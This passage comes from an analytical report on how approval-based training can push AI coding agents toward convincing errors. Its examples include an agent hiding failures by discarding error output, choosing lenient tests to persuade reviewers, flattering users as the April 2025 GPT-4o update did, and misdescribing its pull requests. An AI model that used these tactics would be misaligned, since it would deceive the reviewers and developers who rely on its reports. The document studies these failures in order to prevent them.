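In the earlier example, the agent is correct 70% of the time (*p*), and the reviewer approves 90% of its correct proposals (*t*) and 30% of its wrong ones (*f*), which comes to 72% of all proposals. Suppose the company trains a new version and the approval rate rises to 81%. The table shows two possible explanations, with counts for 2,000 proposals.

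| | *p* | *t* | *f* | Approved | Wrong but approved | Errors among approved work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1,440 (72%) | 180 | 12.5% |
| Agent that is correct more often | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1,620 (81%) | 90 | 5.6% |
| Agent with more convincing errors | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1,620 (81%) | 360 | 22.2% |

Raising *p* by 0.15 adds (*t* − *f*) × 0.15 = 0.09 to the approval rate. Raising *f* by 0.30 adds (1 − *p*) × 0.30, which is also 0.09. A company that records only approvals would see the same increase whether the number of wrong changes it merged had halved or doubled.

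*f* can double even if the reviewer is as careful as before. If the number of convincing errors among the 600 wrong proposals rose from 150 to 375, a reviewer who still approved 90% of convincing errors and 10% of plain ones would approve 360 wrong proposals instead of 180.

### How training changes what a model produces

Whether training raises *p*, *f* or both depends on which outputs earn the most reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula for the effect of such training on any behaviour that can be scored. They assume that training finds the model that maximises

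average reward − (1/*β*) × distance from the base model.

The base model is the model before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Developers often penalise it to stop the model from drifting too far. The number *β* represents optimisation pressure, or how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the base model. The penalty keeps the model almost unchanged when *β* is small and has little effect when *β* is large.

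This problem has an exact solution. For each request, training multiplies the probability of every possible output by exp(*βr*), which is e raised to the power *βr*, where *r* is the output's reward. It then divides by *Z*, the average of exp(*βr*) over the base model's outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Now let *g* be 1 if an output shows the behaviour of interest and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average of *g* is the behaviour's frequency. Theorem 1 is

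new frequency − old frequency = Cov(*g*, exp(*βr*)) / *Z*.

Cov is the covariance, the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when outputs with the behaviour tend to have larger weights than the rest. The formula follows because the frequency of *g* after training is the base model's average of *g* × exp(*βr*), divided by *Z*, and subtracting the old frequency leaves the covariance divided by *Z*. All the averages are over the base model's outputs, so the formula predicts the result of training from what the model already does and how the reward scores it.

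Under weak pressure, exp(*βr*) is close to 1 + *βr* and *Z* is close to 1, so the change is approximately

*β* × Cov(*g*, *r*).

In this case, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when outputs that show it receive more reward on average than outputs that don't.

### Three kinds of proposal

Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study sycophancy, not code review, but it holds for any *g*, including "this proposal is a convincing error". Suppose the base model's proposals for some task are 60% correct, 30% plain errors and 10% convincing errors. The reviewer approves 90% of the correct ones, 20% of the plain errors and 95% of the convincing errors. The reward is the chance of approval, so the rewards are 0.90, 0.20 and 0.95 respectively.

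In the assertion experiment, programmers approved the incorrect assertion for `has_close_elements` slightly more often than the correct one, though the gap could be chance. A wrong proposal could also score higher if it is shorter or tidier than the right one, or if the right one reports a problem the reviewer would rather not have, as an honest repair to the nightly import might.

At *β* = 4, the calculation is:

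| | Base share | Reward | Weight exp(4*r*) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 0.90 | 36.6 | 21.96 | 81.0% |
| Plain error | 30% | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 2.5% |
| Convincing error | 10% | 0.95 | 44.7 | 4.47 | 16.5% |

The fifth column adds up to *Z* = 27.10, and dividing each entry by *Z* gives the new shares. The theorem gives the same answer. For convincing errors, the covariance is 4.47 − 0.10 × 27.10 = 1.76, and dividing that by *Z* gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points.

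Training has cut this proposer's errors from 40% of proposals to 19%. But the share of its errors that are convincing has risen from a quarter to 87%, because training removed nearly all of the plain ones.

The reviewer judges each kind of proposal exactly as before, but now does little to reduce errors. The false approval rate has risen from 0.39 to 0.85, close to the true approval rate of 0.90. Before training, review cut the share of wrong work from 40% to 22%. After training, it cuts that share only from 19% to 18%. The agent has improved, but a team would be mistaken to assume that review still removes almost half of the errors.

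### More pressure

The next table continues the example for other values of *β*. The approval rate is the average reward.

| *β* | Correct | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 69.5% |
| 1 | 70.2% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 81.0% | 2.5% | 16.5% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 78.4% | under 0.1% | 21.5% | 91.1% |
| 28 | 59.7% | about 0% | 40.3% | 92.0% |
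| 100 | 3.9% | about 0% | 96.1% | 94.8% |

The share of correct proposals peaks at about 81.4%, near *β* = 5, and then falls. At *β* = 28 the agent is wrong as often as it was before training, but reviewers approve 92% of its work, up from 69.5%, because all of its errors are now convincing. The approval rate rises throughout, so reviewers can't use it to tell when training starts to make the agent less accurate.

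A lemma from Shapira and colleagues explains the turning point. As *β* increases, the frequency of a behaviour changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward, measured on the model at that value of *β*. In this example, a kind of proposal becomes more common as long as it earns more than the current average reward. Correct work earns 0.90 and the average starts at 0.695, so correct work quickly displaces plain errors at first. Once the plain errors are nearly gone, the average passes 0.90. Only convincing errors are then above average, and they can grow only by displacing correct work.

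These values of *β* don't correspond to any actual training run. They depend on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling *β*. The calculation also keeps the reviewer and the kinds of proposal fixed, while a real company might change its reviewers, reward or training tasks partway through.

The result is very sensitive to the small gap between 0.90 and 0.95. If the rewards are swapped, so that correct work earns 0.95 and convincing errors earn 0.90, strong pressure raises correct work to 91% of proposals at *β* = 10 and 98% at *β* = 40. Convincing errors still increase at first, from 10% to about 12% of proposals, because they earn more than the average proposal. They stay above their original share until *β* is about 8. At *β* = 4 they make up 85% of all errors, almost the same as with the original rewards. A modest amount of training therefore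 makes most of the remaining errors convincing ones, even when reviewers slightly prefer correct work.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Showing the reviewer only the highest-scoring of *N* candidates has a similar effect. For this method, known as best-of-*N*, Theorem 3 gives

new frequency − old frequency = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*ᴺ⁻¹),

where *U* is the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than the one in question. An output wins only if none of the other *N* − 1 candidates beats it, and the chance of that is *U*ᴺ⁻¹. Larger values of *N* put more weight on the very top of the scores.

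In the three-kinds example, with ties broken at random, a convincing error is selected whenever the candidates include one. With N candidates, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9ᴺ. With two candidates, the selected proposal is correct 72% of the time, up from 60% with one, and a convincing error 19% of the time. With four, it is correct 65% of the time and a convincing error 34% of the time. With sixteen, it is correct only 19% of the time and a convincing error 81% of the time.

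Best-of-*N* favors convincing errors so strongly here because it uses only the ranking of the scores. A lead of 0.05 counts as much as a lead of 0.75, whereas training at *β* = 4 gives a convincing error only 1.2 times the weight of a correct proposal. By the same logic, if correct work scored 0.95 and convincing errors 0.90, four candidates would be enough to make the selected proposal correct 97% of the time. In practice, some correct proposals score above some convincing errors and others score below, so the effect would usually be less extreme in either direction.

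Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting for reward makes answers agree more or less with a user who suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then applied best-of-*N* to a separate model. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the questions where correction had.

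So the reward's preference did predict the direction in which selection would change the responses, and on most questions the change was toward the truth. The 30–40% figure is less certain. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the reward models' preferences may partly reflect differences in style, such as a more encouraging tone. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion weights.

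### The same law in real training runs

Theorem 1 assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version without this assumption. For each output, let *ω* be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in a trait's frequency then equals the covariance of *ω* with the trait. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. It holds for any update that doesn't give probability to outputs that previously had none.

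Under the equation, a trait can spread even if the reward does not depend on it, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90% across runs. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model wrong suggestions and checked how far its answers moved when the suggestion changed.

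When suggestions had been right at least half the time during training, five of the nine runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. The effect was close to zero at the end of training if suggestions had been right only 10% or 25% of the time, probably because guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time, so following suggestions beats guessing only if they are right more often than that. The model could have learned the arithmetic instead, since it answered 99% of the test questions correctly when trained without suggestions.

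Although the reward in this experiment had no flaw and was never given for a wrong answer, some of the models learned a habit that produces wrong answers once suggestions become unreliable. A coding agent could similarly learn to add broad exception handlers because they often appear in code that passes review, and then use them where they hide a fault.

The sums of these covariances matched the measured changes in sycophancy to within 0.016 on average across runs. But Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes between one version of a model and the next and does not forecast them. It doesn't explain why five of the nine runs ended in sycophancy and four did not. A company could use it to track a harmful trait during training, but only after deciding what to measure. Convincing errors are hard to measure because somebody has to detect them first. Apollo Research's *Toward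 a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, also addresses this problem, introducing a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### When the reviewer sees only part of the outcome

The three-kinds example assumes that some errors earn high approval but doesn't explain why. One reason is that the reviewer can't see everything that matters. Unlike careless reading, this isn't solved by extra time, because the reviewer doesn't have the information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in that situation.

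In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package for running programs on Nvidia's graphics chips. The reviewer sees only a log. The agent can add `2> /dev/null` to a command to discard its error messages, much as the faulty import discards its exceptions. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. A reviewer who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer this log to one with an error message, and training then favours hiding errors.

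The same reasoning applies to the nightly import if the user judges it only by its log and doesn't read the code, where the exception handler is visible. Suppose a quiet night on which every order arrives is worth 10 to the company. If some orders are damaged, an import that reports them is worth 8, and one that silently drops them is worth 0. A user who sees a quiet log and thinks there is a probability *q* that orders were dropped values the night's import at 10 × (1 − *q*), which is more than 8 whenever *q* is below 0.2. With *q* = 0.05, the user rates the silent failure at 9.5 and the import that reports the damaged orders at 8.

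Greater suspicion causes a different problem. At *q* = 0.3, the agent no longer gains by hiding failures, because the user rates a quiet log at only 7. But the user also gives a 7 to a quiet log on a good night, when it deserves 10. The agent could get a higher rating by printing a line for every order. If this tedious log reduces the night's value to 9 but proves that nothing is missing, the user rates it at 9. Between *q* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, the agent gains both by hiding failures on bad nights and by over-explaining on good ones.

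Lang and colleagues call these two failures *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. The overestimation error is the amount by which the reviewer's estimate exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short; each is otherwise zero. An agent shows deceptive inflation if, compared with some other way of behaving, it increases both the average overestimation error and the value the reviewer perceives. It shows overjustification if, by the same comparison, it reduces both the average underestimation error and the true value. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

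Their central theorem compares an agent that is truly best, but doesn't look best, with one that looks best but isn't. The second agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. To see why, note that

perceived value − true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

Moving from the agent that is best to the one that looks best raises perceived value and lowers true value, so the difference, perceived minus true, grows. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall.

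The theorem assumes that the same outcome always produces the same log, and that training has unlimited comparisons from a reviewer who chooses by expected value, with some random noise. It also assumes that the reviewer's beliefs don't adjust to the agent's behaviour. If the reviewer reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, perceived and true value would be equal on average, but Lang and colleagues consider such a reviewer unrealistic. In the import example, *q* = 0.05 might be quite accurate before training. As training makes hiding more common, *q* ought to rise, but a user who never hears about the dropped orders has no reason to raise it.

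A company might try to correct for the reviewer's limited view by modelling what the reviewer believes after seeing each log. In four small simulations where the ordinary method failed, this found the best behaviour in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. But some information is missing from the ratings. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed its error messages, so no number of ratings can show how those two outcomes differ in value. The simulations also specified the reviewer's beliefs exactly, which nobody could do for a real person.

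### When optimisation does not find convincing errors

Premise 3 fails if reviewers give their highest scores to correct work. It is not enough for correct work to score higher on average. In the three-kinds example, wrong proposals earn an average of 0.39 and correct ones earn 0.90, yet strong pressure still ends in convincing errors. The theorem's exact condition compares the average of exp(*βr*) for wrong and correct outputs, and as *β* grows, that average depends more and more on the best-scoring outputs of each kind. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case where this works in the opposite direction. Sycophantic answers score higher on average, but a few honest answers score so well that strong pressure favours honesty. To judge whether a reward is safe to optimise hard, a company should therefore look at its top-scoring proposals and check how many are wrong. (The same researchers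 derive a penalty for agreement that cancels the shift toward sycophancy.)

Premise 3 also has little effect if the base model rarely produces convincing errors. For a given difference in average weight, the change in a behaviour's frequency is proportional to its base frequency times the frequency of its absence. If convincing errors were 0.1% of proposals instead of 10%, with plain errors making up the difference, training at *β* = 4 would raise them only to about 0.2%. Convincing errors would still overtake correct work at a *β* of about 128, so rarity only delays the problem. Only a behaviour that the model never produces is completely safe from amplification by selection, and a later change to the model or its tasks could still introduce it.

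The opposite happens on hard tasks. Suppose that, with the original rewards, the base model's proposals for a difficult problem are 5% correct, 20% convincing errors and 75% plain errors. At *β* = 4, correct work rises to 15% of proposals, but convincing errors rise to 72%. If correct work instead earns a reward of 0.95 and convincing errors earn 0.90, convincing errors still reach 65%. A small reviewer preference for correct work therefore protects well on tasks the model can usually do but poorly on tasks where it usually fails, and an average over both kinds of task could hide this difference.

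Weak pressure does little damage. At *β* = 0.5, the approximate formula predicts that convincing errors in the original example will rise by 1.3 percentage points, and the exact increase is 1.2. The benefits of weak pressure are smaller too, so a company has a reason to increase it. In this example, the company would be right to do that until *β* reached about 5, but it would need a stronger check than the review itself to find that point.

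## Sycophancy, persuasion and deception

The calculations above treated convincing errors as a single kind of proposal with a high approval rate. But a wrong proposal can win approval in several ways, which call for different precautions. For example, a reviewer who compares the description with the code will catch a false claim, but may miss the main problem if the description is true and leaves it out.

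### What the proposer says and what it intends

The table lists five ways to win approval without doing what the requester wanted, using the nightly import as the example.

| Way of winning approval | Example | Needs a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The developer believes the damaged orders are test data, so the agent drops them | No |
| Arguing well for a wrong answer | The agent gives plausible reasons why the company can safely ignore damaged orders | Yes, at least the conclusion |
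| Selecting true evidence | The agent reports that the import now finishes and the tests pass | No |
| Misdescribing the change | The description promises a warning for each damaged order, but the code gives none | Yes |
| Proposing only what is easy to approve | The agent tidies the log messages and leaves the cause of the damage alone | No |

Training could produce any of the five in an agent that doesn't intend to mislead. An agent intends to mislead if it produces an output *because* the output will give the reviewer a false belief. Deception in the everyday sense requires this intent, but it doesn't require a false statement, since people can deceive by choosing which truths to tell. Any of the five could therefore be deceptive if the agent had this intent.

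Even a false description can be unintended. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. In one case it invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, then wrote working code that followed the rule. According to the study, a bad import or a misnamed field raises an exception at once, while violating a company policy raises no error. The agent may have learned from such feedback that its code succeeds whenever it runs.

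Other models seem to have the relevant information but suppress it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) cites evidence that a model can register a user's claim as false and still agree with it. A company can train such a model to disclose a problem it has detected, but if a model has not detected the problem, only a better check will help.

### Three hard cases

Some changes are easy to approve because their author wrote them to be easy to review, and there is nothing misleading about that. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) looked for eight elements that guidelines recommend in 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects, using data from 2019, before coding agents. Saying what kind of feedback the author wanted was the best predictor of a merge, and it also went with more discussion from reviewers.

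A presentation can reasonably be judged by how it changes the approval rates for correct proposals (*t*) and incorrect ones (*f*). For the reviewer with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3, approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by three. If splitting the change into small steps and pointing out the risky lines moves the rates to 0.95 and 0.15, approval multiplies the odds by 6.3. If a smooth, confident summary instead moves them to 0.95 and 0.5, the multiplier falls to 1.9. Both presentations get more correct proposals approved, but only the first helps the reviewer tell correct proposals from incorrect ones. If 70% of proposals are correct, the helpful presentation lowers the overall approval rate from 72% to 71%, while the confident one raises it to 81.5%, so a company that chose between them by approval rate would wrongly pick the confident summary.

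A true description that omits a weakness is harder to classify. "The import no longer stops at damaged records, and all tests pass" is accurate, but it doesn't mention that the change drops orders. A reviewer who expects agents to report lost data will infer that none is lost, while one who knows that this agent never mentions weaknesses will infer nothing. The omission is deceptive if the agent noticed the dropped orders and left them out to get the change approved, but not if it never noticed them. The description alone can't settle which happened, though the agent's earlier steps may show whether it noticed. Asking whether the change discards any data would force the agent to disclose the weakness or make a claim that someone can check.

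The third case is a proposal that follows a mistaken instruction. Suppose the developer writes, "Just skip the bad records, they're all test data", but some are real orders. The change is wrong because it skips orders the company wanted, but the agent is sycophantic only if it had reason to know better. For example, it is sycophantic if it saw customers' names in the bad records and said nothing, but not if it complied and reported the names, since the developer is then better informed than before.

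An unsure agent may also have good reason to defer to a developer who knows the project. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) therefore measures how much a model's conformity depends on its uncertainty. Some earlier tests counted any change of position after a user objected as sycophancy, which would include sensible revisions of a weak guess.

Coding agents can be sycophantic by making requested edits to code that was already sound. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) studies this as over-compliant refactoring. It notes that existing benchmarks mostly reward agents for resolving an issue and give no credit for leaving sound code alone. It also cites a benchmark of ambiguous requests on which agents often failed to recognise that they lacked information. Asking clarifying questions recovered much of the lost performance.

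### Telling the manager what the manager thinks

Economists studied the same incentive in employees long before anyone trained a language model on ratings. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm judges their work subjectively. The incentive arises even if no one enjoys flattery, because the firm has to reward effort and can judge it only by the supervisor's opinion.

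*Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains the mechanism through a manager who wants to know some number *X*, such as the best setting for a machine. A worker can investigate to get an estimate *S*, which becomes more accurate with effort. The manager has a rougher estimate *B*. If nobody will ever learn the true *X*, the manager can reward the worker only for coming close to *B*. This works as long as the worker doesn't know *B*, because the best way to get close to it is then to estimate *X* accurately. A worker who can learn about *B* directly puts effort into that instead.

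A small calculation shows how strong the pull is. Suppose the errors in *S* and *B* are independent, with variances *σ*²ₛ and *σ*²ʙ, and the worker also picks up a hint *h* about the manager's opinion, with error variance *σ*²ₕ. With no other information about *X*, the report that comes closest to *B* on average is

(1 − *w*)*S* + *wh*, where *w* = (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ʙ) / (*σ*²ₛ + *σ*²ʙ + *σ*²ₕ).

With variances of 1 for the worker, 4 for the manager and 5 for the hint, *w* is one half. If the worker's estimate is 100 and the hint suggests that the manager thinks 80, the worker reports 90. If the manager knows less and has a variance of 14, *w* rises to three quarters and the worker reports 85. A poorly informed manager gets a less honest report because the truth predicts that manager's opinion less well. If the hint is perfect, *w* is one, so the worker repeats the manager's opinion and the manager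 learns nothing.

Developers often give coding agents a nearly perfect hint about what they believe. A request such as "fix the import, I think the parser is choking on accented names" contains the developer's diagnosis, and a reviewer who already believes it may more readily approve a change that fits it. The blog post says that a manager in this model should hide any opinion until the worker has reported, but that real managers of yes-men tend to announce theirs. It suggests that they are showing dominance, or want their own superiors to see a team that agrees. Developers have to say what the program should do, but they can often hold back their guess about the cause of a bug.

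Agreement can also win approval because people take it as a sign of quality. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) summarises a 2006 model by Gentzkow and Shapiro in which an audience that considers one answer more likely treats a report of that answer as evidence that the source is good. This gives a low-quality source a reason to report the answer the audience favours.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest. The equivalent for an AI company would be to stop using approval as a reward. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied that the trade-off between effort and honesty comes from simple incentive schemes, and that a well-designed contract can secure both.

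*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who may favor proposals that are easy to approve. The adviser knows the merits of several projects and wants nearly the same thing as the decision-maker, except that the adviser gives no weight to what the decision-maker would gain by rejecting them all. When rejecting every project is moderately attractive, the adviser leans toward projects that look better once recommended, even if both parties would prefer another. Similarly, a coding agent rewarded for merges gains nothing from a rejection, so it may offer a small patch when the right repair is a large change that the reviewer might turn down.

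### Choosing which test to run

A proposer can win approval for wrong work even if the reviewer is perfectly rational, every statement is true and nothing is concealed. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with an example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction regardless of guilt, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, and must report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

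The example also applies to a proposer that chooses the test for its own code. Of 100 proposals, 30 are correct and 70 are wrong. The reviewer approves a proposal if it is at least 50% likely to be correct. With no test, each proposal has a 30% chance of being correct, so the reviewer rejects them all. With a perfect test, the reviewer approves the 30 correct proposals.

The proposer does best with a test that passes every correct proposal and three sevenths of the wrong ones:

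- correct proposals that pass: 30
- wrong proposals that pass: 70 × 3/7 = 30
- total passes: 60

A proposal that passes has a 30/60 = 50% chance of being correct, which is just enough for the reviewer to approve all 60. No test can get more than 60 proposals approved, because the reviewer approves a group only if at least half of its proposals are correct, and there are only 30 correct proposals.

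This test doesn't help the reviewer. It leads to the right decision on the 30 correct proposals and on the 40 wrong ones that fail it, or 70 out of 100. Rejecting every proposal unread would also have been right 70 times.

A stricter reviewer does much better. If the reviewer requires a 90% chance that a proposal is correct, the same argument limits approvals to 30/0.9, or about 33, of which only about three are wrong. In general, when the share of correct proposals *p* is below the required confidence *θ*, the proposer can get at most a fraction *p*/*θ* of all its proposals approved. When *p* is above *θ*, the reviewer approves everything by default, so the proposer can only lose approvals by offering evidence, such as the result of a revealing test.

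The judge in the model is better protected than most code reviewers, because the judge knows exactly how often an innocent person would fail the investigation. A reviewer who sees "all tests pass" seldom knows how many wrong patches those tests would let through. If the reviewer believes that the test above passes only 10% of wrong proposals, they will put the chance that a passing proposal is correct at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81%, when it is really 50%. An agent can mislead a reviewer in this way by testing the nightly import only with well-formed orders.

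### Raters who prefer the wrong answer

Experiments on whether approval rewards these behaviours began with chat assistants. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure.

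To see whether ratings encourage this, the team analysed 15,000 comparisons in which a person had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favoured truthful responses.

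A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a response endorsing the misconception above a bare denial 95% of the time, which is not very surprising, because a bare denial is unhelpful. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

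Those raters were crowd-workers without internet access, judging conversations in which someone else held the mistaken belief. The wrong responses had to win them over by argument rather than by agreeing with them, so the experiment is better evidence about persuasion than about sycophancy in the narrow sense. The wrong responses were also unusually strong, because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts.

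Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects, as the covariance formula suggests. Choosing the best of several responses reduced some forms of sycophancy. Biased feedback and the repetition of users' mistakes both became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model already did both before that stage, so earlier training must have contributed. When the best of 4,096 responses was chosen from a model told to be sycophantic, about 75% of the selected responses to the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal reward model that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

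### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A year later, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update mentioned earlier on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

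The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can make the reward favor flattery even when they make up less than half of it. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The flattering answer earns the higher total reward once user ratings have more than a quarter of the weight.

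OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite these impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call. The A/B tests were hardly an independent check, since they relied partly on the same ratings that the company had just added to the training.

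In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

The company presented its explanation as an early assessment and has not published a comparison with the same update without the thumbs-up signal, so how much that signal contributed is unknown. Unlike a coding agent's hidden failures, the flattery was visible to anyone, so the episode ended quickly.

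### How sycophantic current models are

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report the broadest recent measurement of sycophancy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Each message described a decision and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. This slant has shown no significant trend since 2024, so newer models are apparently about as slanted as older ones.

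Conlon and Schwardmann's study measures which arguments a chatbot selects, not whether it makes false statements, and a slanted selection can still be useful. In the main experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, some of them after talking to a chatbot. About 62% of the chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning. Even so, the conversations narrowed the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings by about a fifth. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it. A more sycophantic version, with 77% supporting arguments, had almost no effect on the gap, which fits the idea that people discount the slant they are used to but are swayed by any excess.

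Conlon and Schwardmann also found that participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are small, but they are evidence against the view that user approval always pushes models toward more flattery. Companies may already have settled near the level of sycophancy that users like best, which is evidently above zero. The experiment did not measure whether sycophancy makes people more willing to approve a wrong proposal.

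The problem is starker in coding agents, because they act on what the user says. According to *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), standard agents edited source files after more than half of mistaken complaints, and some of the edits broke working code. An agent can make these edits without saying it agrees, so a test that checks only its replies would miss them. The benchmark in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* therefore scores the damage a falsely accused agent leaves in its workspace.

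Some complaints are right, so simply making agents more stubborn would not help. The study of mistaken complaints had agents record which requirements they had tested before they read the user's reply. An agent could then ask for a concrete failing case instead of rewriting code that passed. This cut unnecessary edits by 38% to 60%, depending on the model, and the agents still acted on all 11 valid bug reports in a separate test.

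### Descriptions that do not match the code

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests with inaccurate descriptions did worse in review, which suggests that misdescribing a change doesn't help it get through. They scored 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents on how well the description fitted the change, and flagged 406 (1.7%) as badly mismatched. Projects merged 28.3% of these, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The mismatched ones that were merged took an average of 56 hours, compared with 16 for the others.

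The researchers also read 974 pull requests and classified the 432 whose descriptions were partly or wholly wrong. Of these descriptions, 45% claimed a change that the agent had not made, 22% understated the scope of the change, and 19% had placeholder text or were incomplete.

Much of the gap in merge rates comes from GitHub Copilot, which opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests. Projects merged only eight of those 234. Some agents open a pull request before doing the work, with a description such as "I'm starting to work on it", and if they never do the work, the maintainer has nothing to merge. Without Copilot, the published figures still show a gap, with merge rates of about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others. The association between mismatch and rejection also held when Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change.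 The mismatch may not have caused the rejections, however, because an agent that describes its work badly may also have done it badly.

The scoring method mostly detects crude mismatches. It checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the files it mentions are the kind that changed, and whether its wording fits the type of task. In a validation sample, 74% of the pull requests it flagged were mismatched, and it caught only 55% of the mismatched ones. The description of the nightly import would probably pass, because it is short, like the change, and correctly describes the change as a bug fix.

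These results are good evidence that claiming work one hasn't done is a poor way to get a pull request merged. They are much weaker evidence about omissions. Cursor's agent mostly erred by understating the scope of its changes, and projects merged 68% of its mismatched pull requests and 73% of the others. With only 31 mismatched cases, that difference could easily be chance. If the pattern held in a larger sample, training on merges would teach agents to stop claiming changes they hadn't made, but would give them little reason to report every change they did make.

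## Experiments on training models for approval

Merge records can't show whether training for approval makes errors more convincing, because the agents differ in many ways besides their training. Testing premise 3 directly requires training a model for approval and then measuring how many of its errors reviewers catch. The best-known test used human judges, and other researchers have since challenged its methods. Later experiments replaced the judges with simulated users or studied automated graders.

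### More approval, but no more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. In the other, the model wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

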